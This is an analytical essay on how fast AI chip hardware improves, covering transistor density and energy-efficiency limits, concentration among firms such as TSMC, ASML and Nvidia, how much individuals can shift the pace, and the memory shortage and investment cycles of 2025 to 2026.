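Predictions that lithography will soon reach its limits have often proved premature. In 2023, Asterisk cited a forecast by Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry roadmap, that this would happen around 2029. But ASML and TSMC are now planning larger masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, to make High-NA lithography machines more productive from 2033.

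### How much the next node adds

TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm node in the last quarter of 2025 and plans to begin mass production of its next major node, A14, in 2028. A14 should fit almost 20% more logic circuitry into the same area, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The two nodes are two and a quarter to three years apart, depending on when in 2028 production starts, so density is growing by 6% to 8% a year. At that rate, density doubles in roughly nine to eleven years, whereas doubling every two years would require growth of 41% a year.

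One step by one company is a small sample, but TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Its smaller steps look no faster. A refined 2 nm process scheduled for 2028 adds only 2% to 3% to the density of the version before it (TSMC, 2026). The slowdown also began years ago. Hennessy and Patterson found that by 2018 the transistor density of Intel's processors was about one-fifteenth of what Moore's 1975 prediction implied.

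Energy efficiency is holding up better than density. At the same speed, A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than 2 nm and so do 33% to 43% more work per unit of energy, a gain of 10% to 17% a year.

Denser chips may not be cheaper per transistor. Asterisk cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has risen since. If this one firm's estimates are roughly right, cheaper transistors explain little of the recent fall in the price of AI computing. Buyers may still pay more for newer transistors because they use less power.

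### Where the gains in AI chips come from

The price-performance of AI chips has nevertheless grown by about 49% a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 in constant dollars but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Calculating with fewer bits per number does not explain this alone, because Epoch's measure adjusts for the number of bits. Halving the bits raises measured performance only if it more than doubles the speed. This is possible because the circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits.

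Part of the gain comes from using more silicon. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, which limits the size of a single die. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, is close to that limit, and Blackwell exceeds it by joining two dies. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area of a single exposure and is developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area. The largest, planned for 2028, would hold about ten processor dies and twenty stacks of memory, according to Particle News.

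Larger packages make a chip faster, but they don't necessarily make computing cheaper, since the buyer also pays for the extra silicon. Epoch's data allow a rough split of one generation's gain in performance per dollar between faster dies and cheaper ones. At 2025 prices, the GB200 version of Blackwell gives about 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. It has two dies and about two and a half times the H100's performance, so each die does about 1.25 times as much work as the H100's single die. The remaining factor of 1.4 means buyers paid almost 30% less per die. Some of that fall may reflect a lower profit margin for Nvidia rather than technical progress.

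Specialised circuits are another source of improvement. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and controlling their execution, whereas an AI chip shares that control circuitry among many arithmetic units. AI chips could still improve somewhat. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip is for this kind of arithmetic, that third has about ten times the minimum number of transistors. Designers could remove some of that overhead, but the chip would then be useful for fewer things.

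Moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes around 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. For this reason, designers put high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor and try to reuse each number many times before fetching another.

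According to Asterisk, peak computing speed rose 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the rate at which standard memory can deliver data rose only 30-fold. Better memory and packaging therefore speed up real workloads a lot, but they don't directly raise Epoch's figure, which is based on peak speed.

Several of these gains can't continue indefinitely. Nvidia can't cut its profit margin below zero, and removing all the overhead that Ho and colleagues identify would give a one-time improvement of about tenfold. AI chips have improved much faster than transistors partly because designers started with a lot of waste to remove.

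### How far away the energy limits are

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the most fundamental limit on computing in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, tens of thousands to tens of millions of times that minimum.

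Current types of chips will never get very close to Landauer's bound. Random heat would keep flipping bits held by so little energy, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times more. A chip also needs energy to charge its wires. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a more practical limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit used in nearly all of today's processors.

The researchers add up the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires during one operation on 4-bit numbers. They give each input a range from very optimistic to fairly ordinary, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors switched per operation and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They then draw many random combinations from these ranges, which gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent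 to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that continues, they would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s, about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. They would reach the low end of the range in about 2037 and the high end in about 2049.

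Ho and colleagues call their paper a first pass. Its estimate is probably too generous to CMOS in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. It leaves out moving data to and from memory, which takes most of the energy whenever a chip can't reuse its data. But the estimate also excludes every technology that departs from the usual design: light instead of electric charge, memory that also performs calculations, engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and "reversible" circuits that recover most of the energy in each switch instead of losing it as heat. Any of these might exceed the limit, although chipmakers would have to redesign a great deal to use them.

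A limit on efficiency also limits price-performance, because users pay for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Even if Nvidia gave the chips away, computing with them would become only about eleven times cheaper. Efficiency matters even more for a company that can't get more electricity. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues that power supply, not silicon, now limits how quickly AI companies can add computing capacity. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, capacity can grow only as fast as efficiency, which is 29% a year if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years.

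### Limits and leverage

Each step towards a limit costs more than the last, on top of the rising cost of fabs, and fewer companies can take it. This can give the remaining companies, and anyone who can influence them, more power over the pace. TechNode noted that TSMC's reluctance to buy High-NA machines could affect ASML's plan for large-scale production in 2027 and 2028, and its target of 60 billion euros in revenue in 2030. But delaying a machine doesn't necessarily delay chips by the same number of years. TSMC still plans to release two improved versions of A14 in 2029 without High-NA.

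Physical limits also restrict what a subsidy can achieve. Suppose a government paid half the price of every High-NA machine, so that one cost a chipmaker about as much as a standard EUV machine. Chipmakers would have less reason to wait, but Samsung's technical problems would remain, and chipmakers still couldn't place the gates on a chip much closer together. The subsidy would probably lead chipmakers to adopt High-NA a few years earlier and use fewer exposures, but increase density by much less than the advertised 2.9-fold gain.

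In the research model, halving the world's research leaves chips permanently behind. With a firm physical ceiling, the slower path eventually reaches the same level, and extra research only gets the industry there sooner. For energy efficiency, this difference probably won't matter until the late 2030s at the earliest, so the research model's lags are still a reasonable guide for the next ten years.

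People who want slower progress may get some of it without doing anything. Transistor density is already growing at a fraction of its old rate, and AI chips will also improve more slowly if designers run out of inefficiencies to remove before they find a replacement for CMOS. This slowdown makes it harder to tell whether a policy has changed the pace. If a government restricts chipmaking equipment in 2027 and density grows by only 7% a year until 2030, the restriction may look very effective, even though TSMC had already planned for growth of about 7%.

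## Who decides how fast the industry moves?

TSMC's plans already determine much of how dense chips will be in 2030, so TSMC seems to have a lot of control over how fast they improve. But it depends on companies that are just as dominant at other stages of production, and it has to consider its customers and rivals if it wants to slow down.

Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Chip designers rely on software from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which together hold over 85% of the market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Customers rarely switch, because replacing one program means repeating every later step of the design, and fabs will make a design only if the customer has checked it with programs they specify.

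ASML makes every EUV machine, and TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips (Klingler-Vidra, 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*). TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older nodes, is lower but rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 72.5%, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC (The Tribune, 2026, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). TSMC also controls nearly all CoWoS packaging.

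Competition is strongest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter of 2026, while Samsung reached 33% and Micron had 18% (shares are rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that the same three companies lead the market for ordinary DRAM, where China's CXMT has 9%.

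### Why so few companies are left

Most chipmakers can no longer afford a leading-edge fab. Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Gordon Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an early Intel investor and board member, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025).

| Year | Cost of a leading-edge fab, in dollars of the time |
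|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 4 million |
| 1998 | 1.5 billion |
| 2004 | 2 billion |
| 2010 | 5 billion |
| 2017 | 20 billion (estimate for a future 3 nm fab) |
| 2026 | 10 to 30 billion |

The first figure comes from Potter's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, and the figures for 1998 to 2010 come from *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on Gwern.net. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, made the 2017 estimate. Estimates for 2026 differ partly because fabs differ in size and location. Three additional 2 nm fabs in Taiwan should cost a total of 28.6 billion dollars, or just under 10 billion each, according to Wccftech's *TSMC 2nm process surpass 3nm and 5nm revenue by Q3 2026*. *The Globalized Industry*, a history of chipmaking, puts new Samsung and TSMC projects in South Korea and Arizona at 25 to 30 billion each.

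By these figures, the cost of a fab doubled about every three years until 1998 and has doubled every six and a half to ten years since, so Rock's law overstates the recent increase. One reason is that fabs became more productive. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes an analyst's estimate that a fab cost no more in 2003 than in the late 1990s, although it processed more than twice as many wafers per hour as a fab in the early 1990s.

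Even at the slower rate, the cost has grown beyond what most companies can afford. A 20-billion-dollar fab would cost about two months of TSMC's 2025 sales, but almost three years of sales for GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker. In 2017, GlobalFoundries' chief executive estimated that a fab for 7 nm chips would cost 10 to 12 billion dollars. The company gave up on 7 nm the following year.

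A chipmaker also has to keep an expensive fab full. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion, can process 30,000 wafers a month, and has to pay for itself within five years, before newer nodes lower the price of its chips. Construction and equipment add about $5,600 to the cost of each wafer if the fab is always full, and about $11,100 if it is half empty. The company with the most orders can therefore charge less, or earn more at the same price and spend the difference on the next node. About 20 companies manufactured chips at the 130 nm node of the early 2000s. Only five did at 22 and 20 nm, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete at the leading edge.

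### When the leader falls behind

Intel led the industry for decades before it ran into trouble with its 10 nm node. It introduced 14 nm in 2014 and planned to follow with 10 nm in 2016, but did not ship 10 nm processors in large numbers until 2019. The company was trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, using DUV machines that had to expose some layers several times, and for years too few of the chips worked.

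TSMC and Samsung kept moving to denser processes without waiting for Intel. TSMC's 7 nm process, which is about as dense as Intel's 10 nm, entered volume production in 2018, and its 5 nm process followed in 2020. AMD took customers from Intel with processors made by TSMC. Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own, which TSMC also made.

The industry may still have lost some time. If Intel had kept to its plan, chips of that density would have been on sale about two years before TSMC could make them. But Intel's plan may have been too ambitious for any company, in which case the loss was smaller. AI chips probably weren't delayed, because Nvidia was buying its wafers from TSMC and Samsung.

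A similar failure at TSMC would do more damage. The bank JPMorgan expects TSMC to stay about one generation ahead of Intel and Samsung, according to udn's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. If TSMC got stuck on its next node, one of them would presumably reach it two or three years after TSMC had planned to, but could take much longer to produce enough chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's contract chipmaking sales were 40.2 billion dollars and Samsung's were 3.3 billion.

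Over a year or two, Nvidia may have more influence than TSMC on how much computing a dollar buys. Most of the recent gain in price-performance came with the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, so the measured pace depends heavily on when Nvidia releases a new generation. In 2024, Nvidia had to change part of Blackwell's design because too few working chips were coming off the wafers, and this delayed large shipments by some months. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that redoing a leading-edge design usually costs 50 to 100 million dollars and takes 6 to 12 months. Such a delay is temporary, though, and Google and Amazon can keep improving their own chips in the meantime.

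### A step that nobody would pay for

Chips are made on wafers 300 millimetres across. In 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to work towards 450 mm wafers, with pilot production planned for 2012. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so a fab could make more than twice as many chips from each one. This would have made chips cheaper and more plentiful, but it would not have made transistors smaller.

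Fabs would have needed new versions of nearly every machine to use the larger wafers. Equipment makers had paid much of the cost of the previous move, from 200 to 300 mm, and had waited years to earn it back. This time they would have had only a handful of customers, each of which might have needed fewer machines. Larger wafers would also have saved less on lithography than on other steps. A lithography machine exposes one small area at a time, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area takes about 2.25 times as long to print.

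In 2012, the three chipmakers promised ASML about 1.4 billion euros for research on both 450 mm wafers and EUV. ASML suspended the 450 mm work at the end of 2013, and the chipmakers' joint development programme later ended without leading to a production line. ASML continued its work on EUV, which became standard for making the most advanced chips.

Both projects had the same three sponsors, so a lack of money doesn't explain why only one survived. A single chipmaker could gain an advantage by using EUV for a few layers, even if no other chipmaker did. The larger wafers were of little use unless every equipment maker converted its machines, and none wanted to go first without firm orders. When a step depends on the whole industry, two or three large customers can end it by declining to commit. Dropping the larger wafers may not have slowed progress much, because the chipmakers could have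 been right that the savings wouldn't cover the cost.

High-NA lithography is somewhere in between, because one company can adopt it alone, as Intel is doing, but ASML needs more than one customer to recover its investment. ASML recorded sales of only four High-NA machines in 2025, all for customers' research facilities, according to its *Strategic report*. It expects the machines to begin supporting high-volume production in 2027, but TSMC, its most important customer for advanced machines, is waiting until 2030. ASML could delay the whole industry by failing to deliver a better machine, but it can't make chipmakers use one. Controlling a necessary stage of production therefore gives a company more power to slow the industry than to speed it up.

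### Why the leader keeps going

Economists have long argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitor does, because the monopolist's new products mostly replace sales of its old ones. TSMC has little competition in making the most advanced chips, yet it still introduces a new process every two or three years.

TSMC's customers are one reason it keeps improving its processes. Apple releases new iPhones every year, and TSMC's sales rose in the second quarter of 2026 because Apple was building up stock for the next launch. Nvidia now aims to release new AI chips every year too. Someone who already has a working phone or server has little reason to buy another that is no better, so if TSMC stopped improving its processes, its customers would eventually order fewer wafers. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, argues that manufacturers must deliver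 each new node on time because customers expect regular improvements.

Those customers also lose a lot of money if they are late. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that finishing a chip design in 18 months instead of 24 can be worth over $100 million for a product with $200 million in sales. A designer that expects TSMC to be late therefore has good reason to consider another manufacturer. According to udn, some are already looking at Intel and Samsung because TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone. Customers can also leave quickly once a rival has something better, as Intel's did.

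The newest chips are also the most profitable to sell. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and may charge up to $45,000 for a 1.4 nm one, according to TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, 79% of its wafer revenue came from 7 nm and newer nodes, and it kept 66.4% of revenue after production costs, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. New nodes lower that margin at first, while production is starting up. TSMC can charge such high prices only while no other company offers equivalent chips.

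If TSMC's market position were weaker, it might have to move faster or charge less. Its 1.4 nm process, A14, should be only about 20% denser than 2 nm. If a wafer really costs 50% more, each transistor will cost about 25% more, and customers will mainly be paying for lower power consumption. A near-monopolist's prices may therefore slow the fall in the cost of computing, even when its new nodes arrive on schedule.

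### One engineer, one investor, one customer

If no single company controls the pace, one person can hardly change it much, but a rough estimate of how much is still useful to someone choosing a career or an investment. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that sales of chip design software and related products are 16 to 18 billion dollars a year, and that these sales make up 12% to 15% of chip research spending. This implies total research spending of about 110 to 150 billion dollars a year. They also quote Synopsys's chief executive as saying that research is rising from 6% to 9% of industry sales. Sales were around 800 billion dollars in 2025, so those percentages imply only about half as much research spending.

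The industry spends $130 billion a year, equivalent to employing about 500,000 researchers, assuming each costs $250,000 in pay, equipment and materials. By the lag formula, adding one more researcher for ten years brings chip progress forward by about eight minutes, or about 15 minutes if total spending is only half as large.

Even this assumes that nobody else would have done the work. If an engineer turns down a job at TSMC to slow progress, TSMC will usually hire someone else. If that person is 90% as productive and would otherwise have worked outside the industry, the refusal delays progress by less than a minute. The same applies to an engineer who takes the job to speed progress up.

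A single engineer can do valuable work without noticeably changing the pace. When price-performance grows 49% a year, chips that arrive a year early save their buyers about a third of the cost. At 2025's spending of 196 billion dollars on AI chips, getting them eight minutes early would save buyers nearly a million dollars a year.

Investors have even less influence if they only buy existing shares, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the chipmaker. Someone who funded an extra $1 billion of research a year for a decade would raise world research by about 0.8% and bring progress forward by about three weeks. The effect could be smaller, because a promising project might have found another backer and a new laboratory might hire people away from existing ones.

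A customer's influence depends on whether chips are scarce. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity for 2026, according to Wccftech, so if one cancelled an order, TSMC could sell the wafers to another. The cancellation would change who gets the chips, but not how many TSMC makes. If fabs were half empty, the same cancellation would reduce output. A very large customer can also make a difference by committing early to a new process, because the manufacturer can then build a fab knowing it will have orders.

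### People and companies that are hard to replace

These estimates treat engineers as interchangeable, but some are not. ASML still supports a lithography machine it introduced in the early 1990s, and it says one difficulty is the loss of knowledge as experienced engineers retire. It has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. If a company can forget how parts of a machine it sold for years work, losing the specialists behind an unfinished machine could be much worse.

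Suppose only 300 people in the world can do a piece of research that the next node depends on. If one of them leaves and nobody takes over the work, the lag formula gives a delay of about nine days after ten years, instead of eight minutes. If all 300 worked for the same company and it closed, the industry would have to wait until others had learned the job.

ASML's main optics supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss, is in a similar position. ASML had lent it 1.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, partly to expand Zeiss's production, according to a post on longform.social about ASML's accounts. The post also cites ASML's annual report for the claim that the parts of an EUV machine are too unusual and complex for a second supplier to make economic sense. A shortage of Zeiss mirrors would limit how many EUV machines ASML can make, however much chipmakers are willing to pay.

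Headcount is also a poor guide to influence because a company might do research faster with fewer people. In January 2026, ASML announced changes that could remove a net 1,700 positions, almost 4% of its staff. Most were management roles in its technology and IT departments, and the company said engineers had complained that slow procedures kept them from engineering.

Occasionally one person also changes the direction of research. Around 2000, the industry was preparing to replace lithography machines that used 193 nm light with ones that used 157 nm light, and was having trouble with the lenses. In 2002, Burn Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued for keeping the 193 nm light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength to about 134 nm, so 193 nm light in water could print finer patterns than 157 nm light in air. ASML and others built such machines, chipmakers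 abandoned 157 nm, and ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet machines still use water.

Other researchers were already studying the idea, so the industry would probably have adopted it without Lin, perhaps a year or two later. Even one year is more than 60,000 times the average engineer's effect of eight minutes. That average combines many people whose absence would change nothing with a few who save the industry months or years, and it is usually hard to tell in advance who those few will be.

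## How do investment cycles speed up or hold back the supply of chips?

Burn Lin's idea of printing through water mattered only once chipmakers had bought new machines and built factories to house them. Chipmakers have to decide on such investments years ahead, by guessing how many chips people will want when the factory opens. They often make the same wrong guess at the same time, so the industry swings between shortage and glut. Its capital spending, the money it puts into factories, machines and other long-lived equipment, swings too.

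### How a shortage becomes a glut

A shortage begins when demand exceeds what existing fabs can make, and prices rise until some buyers give up. Manufacturers respond to the high prices by ordering new fabs, which take two to three years to build and tend to open at about the same time. If demand has grown less than expected by then, prices collapse, and manufacturers lose money and cancel their next fabs. A few years later, demand exceeds capacity again.

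Suppose three companies together make 100 million memory chips a year, and demand jumps to 120 million. Each company orders a fab that can make 12 million more, hoping to win more than its share of the new business. Three years later they can make 136 million chips, but demand has only reached 125 million. Each chip costs $10, of which $6 pays for the fab and its machines and $4 for materials, labour and power. The companies have already spent the $6, so they would rather sell a chip for $5 than leave a production line idle. Capacity only about 9% above demand can push the price from, say, $20 during the shortage to not much more than $4, and the companies stop building fabs. If demand then grows 8% a year, it passes their capacity in the second year, and a fab ordered at that point takes two or three years to start production.

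Buyers can make the swings larger. A customer who fears a shortage may order the same chips from two suppliers and plan to cancel one of the orders, which leads manufacturers to overestimate demand. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counts this among the risks in today's memory market.

The last memory bust came in 2022 and 2023, after people who had bought computers and phones during the pandemic stopped buying them. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* (2025). Micron's sales fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion the next, and it cut capital spending by more than a third. Inventories were back to normal by 2024, and within two years there was a severe shortage.

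Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, remembers talking during a bust with a memory executive who was waiting for the right moment to start a fab. Shih now thinks the right moment was then, when the industry was losing money (Roytburg, *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, 2026).

### TSMC's caution

TSMC cut its capital spending from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023, and spent slightly less again in 2024. During those cuts, cloud companies were rushing to build data centres after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. TSMC's spending rose to $41 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and by October it had raised the plan to $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

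In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC's caution is holding back AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they could use or sell more computing than they had. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not electricity. Because a fab takes two to three years to build, Wei expected the money spent in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

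Thompson also thinks TSMC is behaving rationally. Nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are in its fabs, and those costs don't fall when orders do, so building too much can cause huge losses. But if TSMC builds too little, it still sells everything it makes at high prices, and its customers lose the revenue they would have earned with more chips. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. Thompson concludes that pleading with TSMC won't help, and that it would take more risk only if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel.

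TSMC is still not committing very far ahead. In October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that capital spending from 2026 to 2028 would exceed the previous three years' total, which was about $101 billion. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, it could keep that promise by spending only $20 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. Huang also said he expected spending to keep rising with demand.

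### The bottleneck moves

Thompson's argument fits 2026 better than 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the wafers made at 3 to 5 nm. Epoch infers these shares from revenue and estimated prices, so they are uncertain, but errors in the estimates couldn't explain so wide a gap. More leading-edge TSMC fabs built in 2023 would probably have added few AI chips in 2025, because there was no spare packaging or memory.

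TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch uses. Total capital spending can therefore look flat even while the part that matters most grows rapidly.

Logic wafers became a serious constraint in 2026, while packaging was becoming easier to get. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm node at about the same time. They expect AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers and leave out 5 nm, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's 12%.

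TSMC can't respond by buying more chipmaking machines, because they have to stand in a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air, and its cleanrooms are full. Instead, it is running its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity and moving some steps to other fabs.

The quickest way to get more wafers for AI chips is to divert them from other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, provided there was enough memory and packaging. That is more than half the number of AI chips Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025. AI companies would get a far larger share of chip production, while the total would hardly change.

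### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory was even harder to get. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that could rise to almost four times with HBM4, the newest version. As manufacturers moved wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM ran short as well.

Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm TrendForce showing that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, with a further rise of 55% to 60% forecast for the next quarter. Roytburg reports that TrendForce forecast another 58% to 63% for the second quarter of 2026. Together, these increases would multiply the price by 3.5 to 3.9 in nine months. Ordinary DRAM became so profitable that manufacturers had much less reason to favour HBM, and Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to pay more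 for additional supplies.

SK Hynix says customers want twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The actual shortfall is smaller if some customers have placed duplicate orders.

High memory prices also make spending a poor guide to how much computing companies are adding. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. That result is surprising and rests on one forecast, but even if memory's true share is much lower, a good part of the extra money will pay for higher prices rather than more computing.

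The effect on the price-performance of the AI chip itself is smaller. Suppose HBM accounts for $3,000 of the roughly $6,400 it costs to produce a Blackwell B200. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the chip would cost buyers 7% to 9% more. But buyers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for their servers.

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Micron forecasts that supply will be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 and can't yet see when supply will catch up with demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026). In its third-quarter results, SK Hynix (2026) predicted a shortage through 2030. The company also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. But that includes orders still under discussion, and signed contracts cover only a little over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to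 Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Memory makers benefit when buyers believe such forecasts, because a buyer who expects a long shortage will sign sooner and pay more.

Others expect a glut. Kyung Kye-hyun, who used to run Samsung's chip business, predicted in May that supply would jump from late 2027 and that prices would be falling by early 2028, according to 洪友芳's *中企大幅擴產* (2026). Investors have had similar worries (Wang, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, 2026). The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, *Sigmaintell*, 2026).

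The two sides seem to disagree more about demand than about supply. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028, or about 22% a year. Micron, which expects a shortage, forecasts that the industry's DRAM shipments will grow by a little over 20%. Growth of 22% a year would be far too little if AI companies keep expanding as they have, and too much if they slow down sharply. TrendForce's newest forecast is in between. Its quarterly figures, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to a rise in DRAM prices of 8% to 31% over 2027.

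### Did memory makers hold back supply on purpose?

Seventeen American consumers and small businesses allege that the shortage is partly deliberate. In June 2026 they sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which together had more than 91% of DRAM revenue, for conspiring to restrict supply. They say the three companies cut production together from October 2022 to April 2023, moved to HBM together, and then failed to expand despite extraordinary prices. The companies reply that each acted in its own interest and that they behaved alike because they faced the same market.

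On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). She decided only that the allegations were plausible enough to proceed. The companies must answer by 7 December, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027. An appeals court rejected a similar suit in 2022, finding that lawful behaviour more likely explained production cuts in 2016 to 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022).

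The production cuts of 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence of a conspiracy on their own, because a company with months of unsold chips has good reason to make fewer. The slow expansion since then is harder to judge. The research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", but the three companies could each have decided to build cautiously because of the last bust, without any agreement. Either would hold back supply, but a court could intervene only if it found a conspiracy.

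### Who can move the cycle

Large buyers can take over some of the risk that makes manufacturers cautious. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 five-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers owe money even if they no longer want the chips (Fortune, 2026). Each contract sets a minimum and a maximum price. By the end of September, Micron had 26 contracts with about $150 billion of sales still to come, and customers had put up $32 billion as security, most of it in cash (鲍奕龙, *美光电话会*, 2026).

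Micron has little need for the cash, since its operations brought in $44 billion in a single quarter and it intends to return all its spare cash to shareholders over time. The contracts are useful because they make a glut less dangerous. When Micron raised its capital spending plans in September, its chief executive cited the contracts as one reason, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). The company expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, compared with $27.4 billion in all of 2026.

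Micron would have expanded anyway because of record prices, so the contracts explain only part of the increase in spending. Most of the extra money is for construction, much of it for cleanrooms that will open from late 2028. Until then, long-term contracts mainly affect who gets the chips. Customers have already claimed more than three quarters of Micron's output for 2027, and its division supplying phone and PC makers was the only one to ship less memory in the latest quarter.

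New entrants can add supply. In March 2026, Elon Musk announced Terafab, a chip factory in Texas that would make processors and memory for Tesla and SpaceX. Musk said existing manufacturers were expanding too slowly: "We either build the TeraFab, or we don't have the chips" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion 'TeraFab' chip project*). Intel joined the project in April. The long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times Musk's estimate of current world output. Terafab aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, though Musk put "big error bars" on that date (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026).

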